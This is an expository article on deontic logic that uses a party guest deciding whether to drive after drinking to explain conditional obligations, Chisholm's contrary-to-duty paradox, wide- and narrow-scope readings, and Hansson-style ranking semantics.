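# Conditional obligations and conflicting preferences in deontic logic

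## What does "if you have had alcohol, you should not drive" require of a logic?

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what ought to be, what may be and what must not be. Its name comes from the Greek *déon*, meaning "what is binding" or "proper" (Hilpinen and McNamara, in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, 2013). Philosophers have known since the Middle Ages that obligation behaves rather like necessity and permission rather like possibility. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, just as it is possible when its opposite is not necessary.

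The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern subject on that analogy in 1951 with the paper *Deontic Logic* (reprint 1957). There he represented a conditional duty as an obligation with an ordinary "if ... then" inside it. Dissatisfied with the results, he proposed a separate two-place operator for such duties in 1956. In *Deontic Logics* (1967), he wrote that, as far as he knew, it was the first of its kind. His book *Norm and Action* (1963) has a chapter, *Deontic Logic: Hypothetical Norms*, on orders such as "If it starts raining, shut the window".

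Logicians have been slow to agree on how such sentences work. In their *Introduction* to a 1999 volume on norms and information systems, McNamara and Prakken remarked that the logic of conditional obligation still had no common reference system, though the logic of plain obligation had long had one.

### A guest at a party

A guest arrives at a party by car. Three sentences about her evening may be true or false: she has had alcohol (a), she drives (d), and an emergency has arisen (h), such as a friend collapsing and needing a hospital. The usual connectives combine these into longer sentences. "Not-a" is true when a is false, "a and d" when both parts are true, and "a or d" when at least one is. The "if a then d" of elementary logic is false only when a is true and d is false, so it is weaker than the "if" of everyday speech.

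Three sentences, each true or false, combine in eight ways. Each combination can stand for a possible world, a complete way things might go, though the worlds here cover only drink, driving and emergencies.

In deontic logic, OA means "it ought to be that A". PA means "it is permitted that A" and abbreviates the claim that not-A is not obligatory. A is forbidden when not-A is obligatory. The conditional duty "if A, it ought to be that B" is written O(B/A), with the consequent before the antecedent. The alcohol rule is therefore O(not-d/a), where a is "you have had alcohol" and d is "you drive". This notation doesn't yet settle when a conditional duty holds. On the most common account, O(B/A) is true when B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds.

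Both operators are cruder than the English words. "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out that it is a contradiction in this notation, because permission to skip just means that attending is not obligatory. It is safer to read O as a strict "must". O also applies to states of affairs, not to people. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher John Horty, an agent may keep five dollars or gamble them for five more. The best worlds are those where the agent gambles and wins, so "it ought to be that the agent gambles" is true, although few people would conclude that the agent ought to gamble.

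The same sentence can grant a permission or report one, depending on who is speaking. "You may park your car in front of my house" can give permission to park or pass on information about the local parking rules. Von Wright observed in *Norms, Language and Truth*, another chapter of *Norm and Action*, that the sentence is true or false only in the second use. A logic whose sentences are true or false is therefore most easily understood as a logic of reports, in which "the guest ought not to drive" is true when some body of rules in force requires her not to.

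### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system, standard deontic logic (SDL), grew out of von Wright's with a few changes. A world is ideal if everything in it goes as it ought to by the standard in question, and SDL assumes that there is always at least one ideal world. OA is true when A holds in every ideal world, and PA is true when A holds in at least one.

Suppose the standard is that nobody drives after drinking and nobody gets into an emergency. Three of the eight worlds are then ideal: the guest drinks and doesn't drive, she drives sober, or she does neither. She may drink, since she drinks in one ideal world, and she may drive, since she drives in another, but she may not do both. Two acts can therefore each be permitted without being permitted together. Von Wright had already made this point with promises. A person may be free to promise a gift or not, and free to give it or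 not, but not free to promise it and then not give it. There is also no unconditional duty to drive or not to drive, because the ideal worlds differ on that.

Four principles do most of the work in SDL.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, so it ought to be that the guest drives or does not drive. This is a strange duty, because nobody can fail in it. Von Wright left the principle out in 1951 because neither ordinary language nor logical argument seemed to settle the matter, and he later wrote in *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions* that the idea still did not seem to make good sense. The encyclopedia adds that it seems possible for nothing to be obligatory, for instance in a universe before any rational agents existed, but necessitation makes "nothing is obligatory" a contradiction. Most logicians have put up with this because the principle keeps the mathematics simple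 and excludes only codes under which nothing is obligatory.

According to the principle of inheritance, if something is obligatory, so is everything that logically follows from it. If the guest ought to stay sober and drive her friends home, she ought to drive her friends home. Other instances sound less harmless. The Danish jurist Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that if you ought to post a letter, it follows that you ought to post it or burn it. Stephen Langton, who was born in 1150, had noted a similar problem about willing. A man who visits his sick father must have a sick father, yet willing the visit is not willing the sickness. The same problem arises with "ought". If the guest ought to drive her injured friend to hospital, inheritance implies that her friend ought to be injured. Defenders of inheritance reply to Ross that his conclusion is true but misleading to say. Von Wright admitted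 that he had tried to be content with a reply of this sort and had never quite managed it.

Aggregation combines separate duties into one. If the guest ought to stay sober and she ought to drive her friends home, then she ought to do both. This principle is hard to reject if what ought to be the case is whatever holds in every ideal world, because two things that each hold in every ideal world also hold together in every ideal world.

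The ban on conflicts is the principle that OA excludes O(not-A), so the guest cannot have both a duty to drive and a duty not to. It follows from the assumption that there is at least one ideal world, since if she had both duties, she would have to drive and not drive in that world. Von Wright himself appealed to usage, because he thought people will not accept that the same act is both obligatory and forbidden.

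These four principles and ordinary propositional logic give all of SDL. Textbooks usually start instead from an axiom called K, by which O(if A then B) and OA together yield OB. Inheritance then follows from necessitation and K. When B follows from A, "if A then B" is a logical truth and so obligatory by necessitation, and K then yields OB from OA. SDL has no counterpart to the familiar principle that whatever is necessary is true, since what is obligatory may not happen, and this difference is important for what follows.

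Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because researchers no longer treat the system as a standard. Hilpinen and McNamara, in the handbook of Gabbay and colleagues, think that most people in the field would reject at least one of its theorems on some natural reading of O. Researchers still compare their own systems with it.

### Three situations that look alike

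In the simplest case, the guest is free to drink, and the alcohol rule O(not-d/a) is an ordinary conditional obligation. If she has three glasses of wine and takes a taxi home, she has done nothing wrong.

If the guest is the designated driver, she also ought not to drink, written O(not-a). The alcohol rule is unchanged, but its antecedent now describes a breach of duty. This makes it a contrary-to-duty obligation, a rule about what to do once another rule has been broken. If she again drinks three glasses and takes a taxi, she violates the obligation not to drink but complies with the obligation not to drive. Whether a conditional is contrary-to-duty therefore depends on which other obligations hold, not just on its wording.

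A conflict of obligations is a different problem. Suppose the guest is again free to drink, and has done so, when her friend collapses and driving is the only way to get to the hospital. She ought to drive if there is an emergency, O(d/h), and she ought not to drive if she has had alcohol, O(not-d/a). Both antecedents are true. The two rules are compatible on most evenings, but here she cannot satisfy both.

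In some conflicts, one obligation clearly overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch and whose child then starts to choke. The person has both obligations and cannot meet both, but the child plainly comes first, and people would say that the duty to keep appointments has an exception here. The encyclopedia reserves the word "dilemma" for conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. Whether the guest faces a dilemma depends on details that the letters a, d and h leave out, such as how drunk she is and how ill her friend is.

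Contrary-to-duty cases and conflicts are easy to confuse because both leave some duty unmet. The designated driver could have kept all her duties by staying sober, whereas the guest in the emergency got into her conflict without breaking any rule. Thomas Aquinas drew a related distinction, which von Wright reports in a footnote to the 1951 paper with thanks to Peter Geach: a person can be left with only forbidden options, but only as a result of an earlier wrong. On that view, a designated driver who drinks and then meets an emergency can be left with no permissible option, but a guest who was free to drink cannot, so one of her two duties must give way. Modern logicians have also mostly treated the two topics separately. McNamara and Prakken knew of nobody who had tried to solve the contrary-to-duty puzzles by allowing obligations to conflict.

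### What a formalisation has to deliver

Four sentences about a designated driver make a good test for a logic: she ought not to drink; if she does not drink, she ought to drive; if she does drink, she ought not to drive; she drinks. Situations like this occur, so the formulas that represent the four sentences should be consistent. Roderick Chisholm published four sentences of the same form in 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours.

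The four sentences should also be independent. A host could state any three without the fourth, so if a translation makes one of them follow from the others, it has lost part of that sentence's meaning. Some logicians require more. Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn, for instance, required the two conditionals to have the same logical form, on the reasonable ground that they look the same in English.

The guest also needs guidance for the situation she is actually in, which plain SDL handles badly. Suppose she is the designated driver, and in every ideal world she is sober and drives her friends home, so that Od is true. If she drinks, the ideal worlds don't change, so it remains true that she ought to drive, which is terrible advice for a drunk person. The logic should let us infer from the fact that she has been drinking, and the rule for that case, that she should not drive now.

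That conclusion must not cancel the earlier duty. If the logic drops "she ought not to drink" once she has drunk, it no longer shows a violation, and nothing distinguishes her from the guest who was free to drink. Apologies, blame and penalties all depend on that distinction. McNamara and Prakken mention the practical case of library databases, which must keep the rule that readers return books within three weeks alongside the record that a reader did not.

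Lastly, a formalisation has to tolerate exceptions and conflicts. O(not-d/a) should not automatically imply that the guest ought not to drive if she has had alcohol and there is an emergency. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that there is poison in it. The legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón argued that a logic of reports about norms must allow for conflicts, whatever one thinks of the norms themselves, because a legislature can pass two incompatible laws and someone has to be able to say so without self-contradiction. SDL does not allow for such a report. Broersen and colleagues consider this enough to make the early systems unsuitable for analysing how people reason with norms.

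It is hard for a logic to let a rule guide action while also allowing exceptions. A guest who has had three glasses of wine should be able to conclude, from the rule and that fact alone, that she must not drive. If she then learns that her friend has collapsed, the rule and the fact should perhaps no longer support that conclusion. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

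## Why can the rule not be written with the ordinary "if" of logic?

The alcohol rule has so far had a notation of its own, O(not-d/a). It would be more economical to build the rule from two things that logicians already have, the operator O and the "if ... then" of elementary logic. Logicians call that connective the material conditional. In notation it becomes "a implies b", which leaves "if" free for ordinary English. Its truth depends only on the truth of its two parts:

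| She has had alcohol (a) | She does not drive (not-d) | a implies not-d |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Most of the problems come from the last two rows, where the antecedent is false. A material conditional is true in those rows whatever its consequent, so "a implies not-d" means only "she has had no alcohol, or she does not drive".

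The O can govern only the consequent (narrow scope), as in "a implies O(not-d)", or the whole conditional (wide scope), as in "O(a implies not-d)". English speakers hardly notice the difference. Ostalé García (2014), in *Sellars y los imperativos contrarios al deber*, takes the sentence "John has to carry a passport if he travels by plane" and imagines two police officers, each enforcing one version. Both would watch John, ask for his passport if he boarded a plane, and order him off if he had none. Yet in SDL neither formula follows from the other. The wide version depends only on what happens in the ideal worlds, while the narrow version also depends on what John actually does.

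### Narrow scope

The narrow version gives the guest the guidance she needs once she has been drinking. From "a implies O(not-d)" and a, she can infer O(not-d) by modus ponens, the step from "A implies B" and A to B. The trouble starts with a guest who has stayed sober:

1. Not-a. She has had no alcohol.
2. Not-a implies (a implies O(not-d)). This is a logical truth, by the last two rows of the table.
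3. Therefore a implies O(not-d).

The rule follows from her sobriety alone, without any legal or moral premise. The same argument works with O(d) in place of O(not-d), so it is also true that if she has had alcohol, she ought to drive. Any other consequent would work too. The host cannot safely reject such rules either, because the negation of "a implies O(d)" is true only when a is true and O(d) is false. Anyone who denies that the guest ought to drive if she has had alcohol therefore asserts that she has had some.

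A material conditional is also true whenever its consequent is true. Let a mean that the designated driver has been drinking, and O(d) that she ought to drive her friends home. If O(d) is true, then so is "a implies O(d)", the rule that she should drive if she has been drinking.

The ordinary "if" also fails in emergencies. With it, the two rules would be "a implies O(not-d)" and "h implies O(d)". If the guest has been drinking when her friend collapses, modus ponens yields O(not-d) from the first rule and O(d) from the second, which violates SDL's ban on conflicts.

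### Wide scope

O(a implies not-d) is true when no ideal world contains both drinking and driving. For a guest who is free to drink, this is a fair rendering of the rule, and it does not become true merely because she happens to be sober. It goes wrong when she is the designated driver:

1. O(not-a). She ought not to drink.
2. Not-a implies (a implies not-d). This is a logical truth, as before.
3. Therefore O(a implies not-d), by inheritance.

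Here we have derived a rule about what to do after drinking from the duty not to drink. The same derivation works with d in place of not-d, so it also gives the opposite rule. The logician Arthur Prior raised this difficulty in 1954. Ostalé García illustrates it with theft. If John ought not to steal, then it ought to be that he returns the goods if he steals, and it also ought to be that he doesn't return them if he steals.

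According to Ostalé García, neither Prior nor Chisholm considered the theorem itself paradoxical. If nobody steals in any ideal world, no ideal world contains a thief who keeps the goods, or one who returns them. The absurdity comes from reading the formula as "if John steals, he ought to return what he stole".

A wide-scope rule also still holds when any condition is added to its antecedent. "a implies not-d" logically implies "(a and h) implies not-d", so by inheritance O(a implies not-d) yields O((a and h) implies not-d). The same step works for any further condition, for instance that the friend is bleeding and nobody else can drive, so a rule in this form can have no exceptions.

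With the emergency rule O(h implies d) added, SDL yields O(not-(a and h)), meaning that drinking and an emergency ought not to occur together. This follows because no ideal world contains both drinking and driving, and none contains an emergency in which the guest fails to drive. The result avoids the contradiction that narrow scope produced, but it is useless to a guest who has been drinking and whose friend is on the floor, since she can infer only that the situation ought not to have arisen.

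Contraposition is a further problem. "A implies B" is equivalent to "not-B implies not-A", so O(a implies not-d) and O(d implies not-a) are the same obligation. This does little harm to the alcohol rule, since "if you are driving, you should not have had alcohol" is decent advice. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, shows that it does more harm to other rules, using the order to show your driver's licence if the police stop you. Contraposed, the order is to make sure the police don't stop you if you cannot show a licence, perhaps because you have none, which is hardly what the speaker meant.

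It is tempting to reply that being stopped is not up to the driver, and that contraposition misfires only because it turns a circumstance into a task. Hansen answers with a pair of orders: wear your best suit if it does not rain, and wear a raincoat if it does. Let r be "it rains", s "you wear the suit" and c "you wear the raincoat":

1. O(not-r implies s). This is the order about the suit.
2. O(not-s implies r), from line 1 by contraposition.
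3. O(r implies c). This is the order about the raincoat.
4. O(not-s implies c), from lines 2 and 3, because "not-s implies r" and "r implies c" together imply "not-s implies c".

If the suit is in the laundry, you must wear a raincoat, whatever the weather. You control whether you wear a raincoat, so the reply about control fails. Neither order is strange on its own, and nobody has broken a duty, so wide scope has problems even with everyday instructions.

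### Chisholm's four sentences

Prior suggested in 1955 that narrow scope might be the better choice for rules about broken duties. Chisholm, an American philosopher, closed off that way out in 1963, in a four-page article in the journal *Analysis*, with the example of the man who ought to help his neighbours. Later writers call him Jones:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
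2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells his neighbours he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

As Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, remark, people call such cases paradoxical only because they are hard to formalise. A formalisation has to keep the four sentences consistent and independent. Let g be "Jones goes" and t "Jones tells them he is coming". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three ways of putting the sentences into SDL:

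| Sentence | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(g) | O(g) | O(g) |
| 2 | O(g implies t) | O(g implies t) | g implies O(t) |
| 3 | not-g implies O(not-t) | O(not-g implies not-t) | not-g implies O(not-t) |
| 4 | not-g | not-g | not-g |
| Result | contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

The first version keeps closest to the English, with "ought" outside the "if" in the second sentence and inside it in the third. It leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

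1. O(g) and O(g implies t) yield O(t), by axiom K.
2. Not-g and "not-g implies O(not-t)" yield O(not-t), by modus ponens.
3. O(t) excludes O(not-t), by the ban on conflicts.

So Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming and also ought not to tell them, but SDL does not allow both. The designated driver example leads to the same problem. Replacing g with not-a and t with d in the derivation gives both O(d) and O(not-d).

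The second version gives both conditionals wide scope. It is consistent, but the third sentence is now redundant. Because "g implies (not-g implies not-t)" is a logical truth, O(g) yields O(not-g implies not-t) by inheritance. This is Prior's difficulty again. A speaker who told Jones only that he ought to go would already have told him what to do if he stayed at home.

In the third version both conditionals have narrow scope, so the second sentence is redundant. "Not-g implies (g implies O(t))" is a logical truth, so "g implies O(t)" follows from the fact that Jones does not go. But we cannot infer from Jones's staying at home that he would have had a duty to announce his visit had he gone.

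The remaining combination, which gives the second sentence narrow scope and the third wide scope, has both redundancies. *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* includes it for completeness.

Ostalé García points out that Chisholm used the four sentences to reject one formalisation of the third, not to construct a paradox. Prior's argument had already ruled out wide scope for the third sentence. If the third has narrow scope instead, giving the second wide scope leads to a contradiction, and giving the second narrow scope makes it redundant. Chisholm concluded that most of the recent deontic logics "cannot be applied to situations in which we wish to assert such imperatives".

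If we keep the first version but drop the ban on conflicts, the derivation still ends with both O(t) and O(not-t), though this is no longer a formal contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has an example that makes this result hard to accept. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. If you keep the promise, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, and if you break it, you ought to. You break it. Without the ban, it follows that you ought to apologise and also ought not to, but the story contains no such dilemma, because you just owe your friend an apology. There may be good reasons for a logic to allow conflicts, but this case does not provide one.

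One could also insist that the four English sentences really are inconsistent, or that one of them is redundant. The encyclopedia grants that people may sometimes contradict themselves when they talk about broken duties, but that does not show that they always do, and there seems to be no independent reason to think so in Jones's case.

### Broome and the philosophy of rationality

Wide scope has also been used outside deontic logic. The philosopher John Broome defended it in *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)* (1999) for a class of demands that he thought philosophers had confused with reasons. Many of these demands concern how a person's beliefs and intentions fit together. For example, if you believe that it is raining, you ought to believe that there is precipitation, since the first obviously entails the second.

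*Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* explains the problem with giving the "ought" narrow scope. Suppose someone believes that it is raining only because they feel gloomy, before they have opened their eyes. With narrow scope, it follows by modus ponens that they ought to believe that there is precipitation. And since every proposition entails itself, they also ought to believe that it is raining, simply because they already do. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when a belief that a person has no good reason to hold becomes one that they ought to hold. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* has a case with a worse conclusion. Suppose that you want to poison your aunt, and that if you want to poison her, you ought to use cyanide. With narrow scope, it follows that you ought to give her cyanide.

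Wide scope blocks both inferences. The requirement is only that you use cyanide if you want to poison your aunt, and you can meet it by giving up the plan. The gloomy person can meet theirs by no longer believing that it is raining.

The formula O(a implies not-d) suits rules that forbid a combination of acts and let the person choose which one to avoid. The alcohol rule works this way for a guest who may drink and has not yet decided how to get home. She can comply by not drinking or by not driving. As long as both options are open, the formula describes her position rather well.

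Even for rational requirements, though, Broome thought the material conditional was not enough. Suppose you ought to believe that you have hands. "You believe that you have hands" is logically equivalent to "if snow is white or not white, you believe that you have hands", because the antecedent must be true. If the material conditional were enough, a triviality about snow would therefore require you to believe that you have hands. Broome asked instead for a material conditional "with determination added, from left to right", but said little more about what this addition is.

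Niko Kolodny objects that wide scope also makes compliance too easy. You could satisfy the requirement about rain either by drawing the conclusion or by dropping the belief in rain. Kolodny thinks that only drawing the conclusion counts, because such requirements concern reasoning from the content of one attitude to another. Some philosophers think the choice of scope matters less than this dispute suggests. According to Fink's *The Property of Rationality*, Broome himself held that whether a person is fully rational does not depend on the scope of the requirements.

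Wide scope is attractive because a person can comply by making the antecedent false, but this does not help with a contrary-to-duty rule. The designated driver already has a duty to make the antecedent false, and that duty, O(not-a), entails O(a implies not-d) without any separate rule about driving. It also entails O(a implies d). Moreover, the rule is for a driver who has already broken her first duty and cannot undo the three glasses of wine she drank. SDL does not let her derive O(not-d) from a and O(a implies not-d). Blocking this kind of inference protected the aunt from the cyanide, but here it leaves the driver without an instruction not to drive.

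Replacing the ordinary "if" inside the O with a stronger conditional, the counterfactual, does not solve the problem either. "If she were to do A, she would do B" is true when B holds in the A-worlds most similar to the world in question. *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* tests this on the rule that if you sin, you ought to repent. With wide scope, the rule becomes "it ought to be that, if you were to sin, you would repent", which requires the counterfactual to be true in every ideal world. But in some ideal worlds you may be a saint, who would sin only if you had a very different character, and a person with that character might not repent. The counterfactual is false there, so the formalised rule is false, although the English rule seems true. The problem is that the A-worlds most similar to an ideal world need not be the best A-worlds, and changing the conditional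 again would not obviously fix that.

### An operator or an "if" of its own

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is almost universally accepted that no combination of a one-place O and the material conditional can express Chisholm's third sentence. Logicians have drawn two different lessons from this.

Many logicians adopted von Wright's two-place operator O(B/A), which cannot be split into an "ought" and an "if". Von Wright had introduced it in reply to Prior, seven years before Chisholm's article. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer (1983) compare two such systems and find that both block the bad inferences. O(B/A) follows neither from not-A nor from O(not-A), and it does not yield O(B/A and C). Chisholm's second and third sentences become O(t/g) and O(not-t/not-g), which have the same form, and the four sentences are consistent and independent. The two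 systems differ on whether O(B/A) yields OB when A is true or when A is obligatory.

Others kept the one-place O and looked for a better "if". Saint-Croix and Thomason think a theory that builds the conditional "ought" out of its parts is always preferable if the evidence permits it, since English has separate words "if" and "ought" and often uses each without the other. They also warn that a new conditional will not solve everything. Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he will not, so he ought to tell them that he isn't coming. By aggregation, he ought to help them and tell them that he isn't coming, which is plainly false. This argument contains no "if", so a repaired conditional is only part of what Chisholm's case requires. New treatments were still appearing in 2021, when Won published *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*.

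A new symbol does not solve the problem by itself either. Hansen writes conditional orders with a special arrow and then asks which duties they produce. Two ways of reasoning about these orders seem harmless. The first is to argue by cases, so that if a duty arises whether or not it rains, it holds unconditionally. The second is to use all the facts of each case when working out what the orders demand in it. Hansen proved that allowing both in full produces exactly the same duties as material conditionals, including the earlier result that someone whose best suit is in the laundry has to put on the raincoat. Anyone who introduces O(B/A) must therefore also explain when it is true.

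## How does a ranking of worlds give the conditional "ought" a meaning?

SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. The most common account of O(B/A) instead uses an ideality ranking, on which some non-ideal worlds are better than others. David Lewis introduces the idea with a robbery in a 1974 article collected in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000). It ought not to be that someone robs you, so it ought not to be that someone robs you and someone else then helps. But if someone has robbed you, someone ought to help. You are not robbed in the best worlds, but in the best of the worlds where you are robbed, someone helps you.

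Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, traces the approach to Sven Danielsson (1968) and Bengt Hansson (1969). On Hansson's account, O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best A-worlds, meaning the best of the worlds where A holds. P(B/A), "if A, it is permitted that B", is true when B holds in at least one of the best A-worlds. An unconditional duty has a trivially true antecedent, which excludes no worlds, so OA is true when A holds in all the best worlds overall.

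The ranking is an input to this semantics. Lewis deliberately leaves open where it comes from and what would justify it. Building a ranking from a list of rules is a separate problem.

### Four worlds at the party

Leave emergencies aside for the moment, and suppose that the guest is free to drink. The only bad outcome is that she drinks and drives:

| World | Drinks (a) | Drives (d) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
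| Wine, then a taxi | yes | no | top |
| Sober at the wheel | no | yes | top |
| Sober in a taxi | no | no | top |
| Drunk at the wheel | yes | yes | bottom |

She drinks in two of these worlds, and the one with the taxi is better, so O(not-d/a) is true. O(not-d) is false because she drives home sober in one of the top worlds, and O(not-a) is false because she has wine in another. The guest therefore has the conditional duty but neither unconditional duty, which is what the host had in mind.

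The truth of O(not-d/a) does not depend on whether she has actually been drinking. This avoids the main problem with the narrow-scope reading, under which any rule about drinking was true if the guest was sober. It also means that O(not-d/a) and a do not together entail O(not-d).

The designated driver example needs a ranking with a third level. The best world is the one where she stays sober and drives her friends. The two worlds where she doesn't drive tie in the middle, and drunk driving is again at the bottom. On this ranking, O(not-a) and O(d/not-a) are true. O(not-d/a) is also true, since the better of the two worlds where she drinks is the one with the taxi. SDL cannot rank one of those two worlds above the other, because neither is ideal. The ranking also avoids Prior's difficulty. O(d/a) is false, so the duty to stay sober no longer implies that she ought to drive if she drinks.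 Parent models Chisholm's four sentences about Jones with a ranking of the same shape.

### Which inferences hold

Aggregation holds for a fixed antecedent on any ranking, for the same reason as in SDL. So does inheritance, so the ranking doesn't solve the problem of Ross's letter. If the guest ought to take a taxi after drinking, it still follows that she ought to take a taxi or drive.

Reasoning by cases is also valid. Suppose that she ought to take a taxi if it rains and also ought to take one if it doesn't. In general, O(C/A) and O(C/B) yield O(C/A or B):

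1. Take any world w that is among the best where "A or B" holds.
2. At least one of A and B holds in w. Suppose it is A.
3. Every A-world is also a world where "A or B" holds, so w does as well against the A-worlds alone as it did against the larger group.
4. So w is among the best A-worlds, and C holds in it. The argument for B is the same.

By a similar argument, the wide-scope formula O(a implies not-d) follows from O(not-d/a), because any a-world among the best worlds overall is also among the best a-worlds. The converse inference fails for the designated driver, because O(a implies d) is true and O(d/a) is false.

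O(A/A) is always true, because every best A-world is an A-world, but this principle has caused a lot of argument. It implies that if the guest has been drinking, she ought to have been drinking, and that if someone robs you, they ought to rob you. Hansson defended the principle, and Parent reports that the debate has continued. The principle is harmless if we read O(B/A) as a conditional ideal, a claim about what the best A-worlds are like, but absurd if we read it as advice to a robber. Reading "ought" as a judgment made after the fact doesn't help much either.

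### Which inferences fail

To refute a pattern of inference, one ranking is enough. For strengthening the antecedent we need emergencies again, and so eight worlds:

| Level | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | No emergency, and she does not both drink and drive (three worlds) |
| 2 | Emergency, and she drives sober |
| 3 | Emergency, and she drives after drinking |
| 4 (worst) | Emergency, and she does not drive (two worlds); no emergency, and she drives after drinking |

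The best world where she drinks is on level 1, and she doesn't drive in it, so O(not-d/a) is true. But the best world where she drinks and there is an emergency is on level 3, and she drives in it, so O(not-d/a and h) is false and O(d/a and h) is true. The alcohol rule now has an exception, which a wide-scope formula in SDL would not allow.

The same ranking is a counterexample to chaining, the inference from O(B/A) and O(C/B) to O(C/A). O(a/a and h) is trivially true and O(not-d/a) is true, but O(not-d/a and h) is not true.

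Some critics object to the whole approach because it loses strengthening. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, reply that this loss is exactly what should follow from the idea of "most ideal worlds". The emergency example supports their reply. However, the judgment that the guest should drive comes from whoever put level 3 above level 4, not from the logic.

Contraposition fails for the designated driver. The rule O(d/not-a) means that she ought to drive if she is sober. Its contrapositive, O(a/not-d), means that she ought to have been drinking if she doesn't drive. She doesn't drive in either of the two middle worlds, and she is sober in one of them, so the contrapositive is false.

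Some awkward examples remain, because a contraposed rule can still be true on a particular ranking. Hansen's two orders were to wear your best suit if it does not rain and a raincoat if it does. Suppose that the worlds where you do as you were told tie at the top and all the others tie below them. The best worlds without the suit are then rainy ones with a raincoat, so it is true that if you aren't wearing the suit, you ought to wear a raincoat. With wide scope, this conclusion held whatever the weather. The ranking improves on that, because the conclusion is no longer true once we add to the antecedent that it is dry, since a raincoat makes no difference to the rank of a dry world without the suit. But someone who knows only that the suit is in the laundry is still told to wear a raincoat, which is strange advice. This happens because the best worlds can differ from the others in their weather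 as well as in what people do.

### Adding a fact safely

If any new fact could cancel a rule, the rule would be useless. The guest should not have to start again because the music is loud. Two restricted forms of strengthening fill the gap:

- **Cautious monotony:** O(B/A) and O(C/A) yield O(C/A and B).
- **Rational monotony:** P(B/A) and O(C/A) yield O(C/A and B).

Cautious monotony lets us add a fact to the condition of an obligation when that fact was itself obligatory under the same condition. If a guest who has been drinking ought to leave her car and ought to tell the host where it is, then once she has left the car she still ought to tell the host. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, a 2023 paper on automated proof, interprets the principle to mean that complying with one obligation does not modify the others that arise in the same context.

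Rational monotony lets us add to an obligation's condition anything that is permitted under that condition. The music is loud in some of the best worlds where the guest drinks, so she still ought not to drive if she drinks and the music is loud. None of those best worlds contains an emergency (h), so P(h/a) is false and, as we would want, the principle doesn't apply to h.

Neither principle holds on every ranking. Say for now that a world is among the best when no other is better. Cautious monotony then needs a condition called smoothness, which means that every A-world is either among the best A-worlds or worse than one of them. To see why this is enough, let w be one of the best worlds where A and B both hold. If w were not among the best A-worlds, some best A-world v would be better than w. B would also hold in v by O(B/A), which contradicts the choice of w. So w is among the best A-worlds,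 and C holds in it by O(C/A).

Without smoothness, the principle can fail with only three worlds. Suppose a guest who has been drinking can go home by taxi, by bus or on foot. Her family ranks the taxi above the bus and the bus above walking, but has never compared the taxi with walking. Only the taxi is unbeaten, so she ought to take the taxi and ought not to take the bus. If we add the condition that she doesn't take the bus, only the taxi and walking are left. Neither is ranked above the other, so she no longer has a duty to take the taxi.

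Rational monotony needs stronger assumptions about the ranking. Suppose that O(C/A) and P(B/A) are true, so that B holds in some best A-world v, and let w again be among the best worlds where A and B both hold. If all worlds are comparable, w is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as every A-world. If the ranking is also transitive, w is at least as good as every A-world. So w is a best A-world, and C holds in it.

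The proof fails when some worlds are not comparable. Suppose that the guest can thank her host with a bottle, with or without a card, or by washing up. The bottle is better with a card, but washing up is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the bottle, with or without the card. The unbeaten options are the bottle with a card and washing up, so she ought to write a card or wash up, and she may leave out the card. By rational monotony, a guest who has no card would then have to wash up. But among the options without a card, the bottle is unbeaten too. I think the principle is wrong here, and that forgetting the card does not oblige the guest to wash up.

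### Unbeaten, or at least as good as all the rest?

So far, "best" has meant "unbeaten", and logicians call unbeaten worlds maximal. On a stricter reading, a world is best only if it is at least as good as every other candidate, and such worlds are called optimal. The two readings pick out the same worlds when all worlds are comparable, but they can differ when some worlds are not.

None of the three ways of thanking the host is at least as good as both of the others, so none is optimal. If there are no best worlds, any B trivially holds in all of them, so every obligation is true, including that the guest ought to bring a bottle and that the guest ought not to.

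The difference matters most in a dilemma. Suppose driving drunk and leaving the friend on the floor are not comparable. If best means maximal, both options are among the best, so the guest may do either and has no duty to do either one in particular. If best means optimal, no option is best, so everything is obligatory. Neither result describes a dilemma, in which someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both.

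On the optimal reading, rational monotony needs only transitivity. Spohn's *An analysis of Hansson's dyadic deontic logic* (1975) gives axioms for the strongest of Hansson's three systems and shows that the comparability requirement can be dropped without loss. Parent points out that this works only because Spohn read "best" as optimal. On the other reading, the guest without a card is a counterexample.

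### When there is no best world

Suppose the guest has promised to leave by midnight and is still there. The sooner she leaves after midnight, the better. There is no first moment after midnight, so for every world where she leaves late, there is a better one where she still leaves late but a little earlier. None of these worlds is best, so on Hansson's truth condition everything is obligatory for a guest who leaves late, including staying until dawn.

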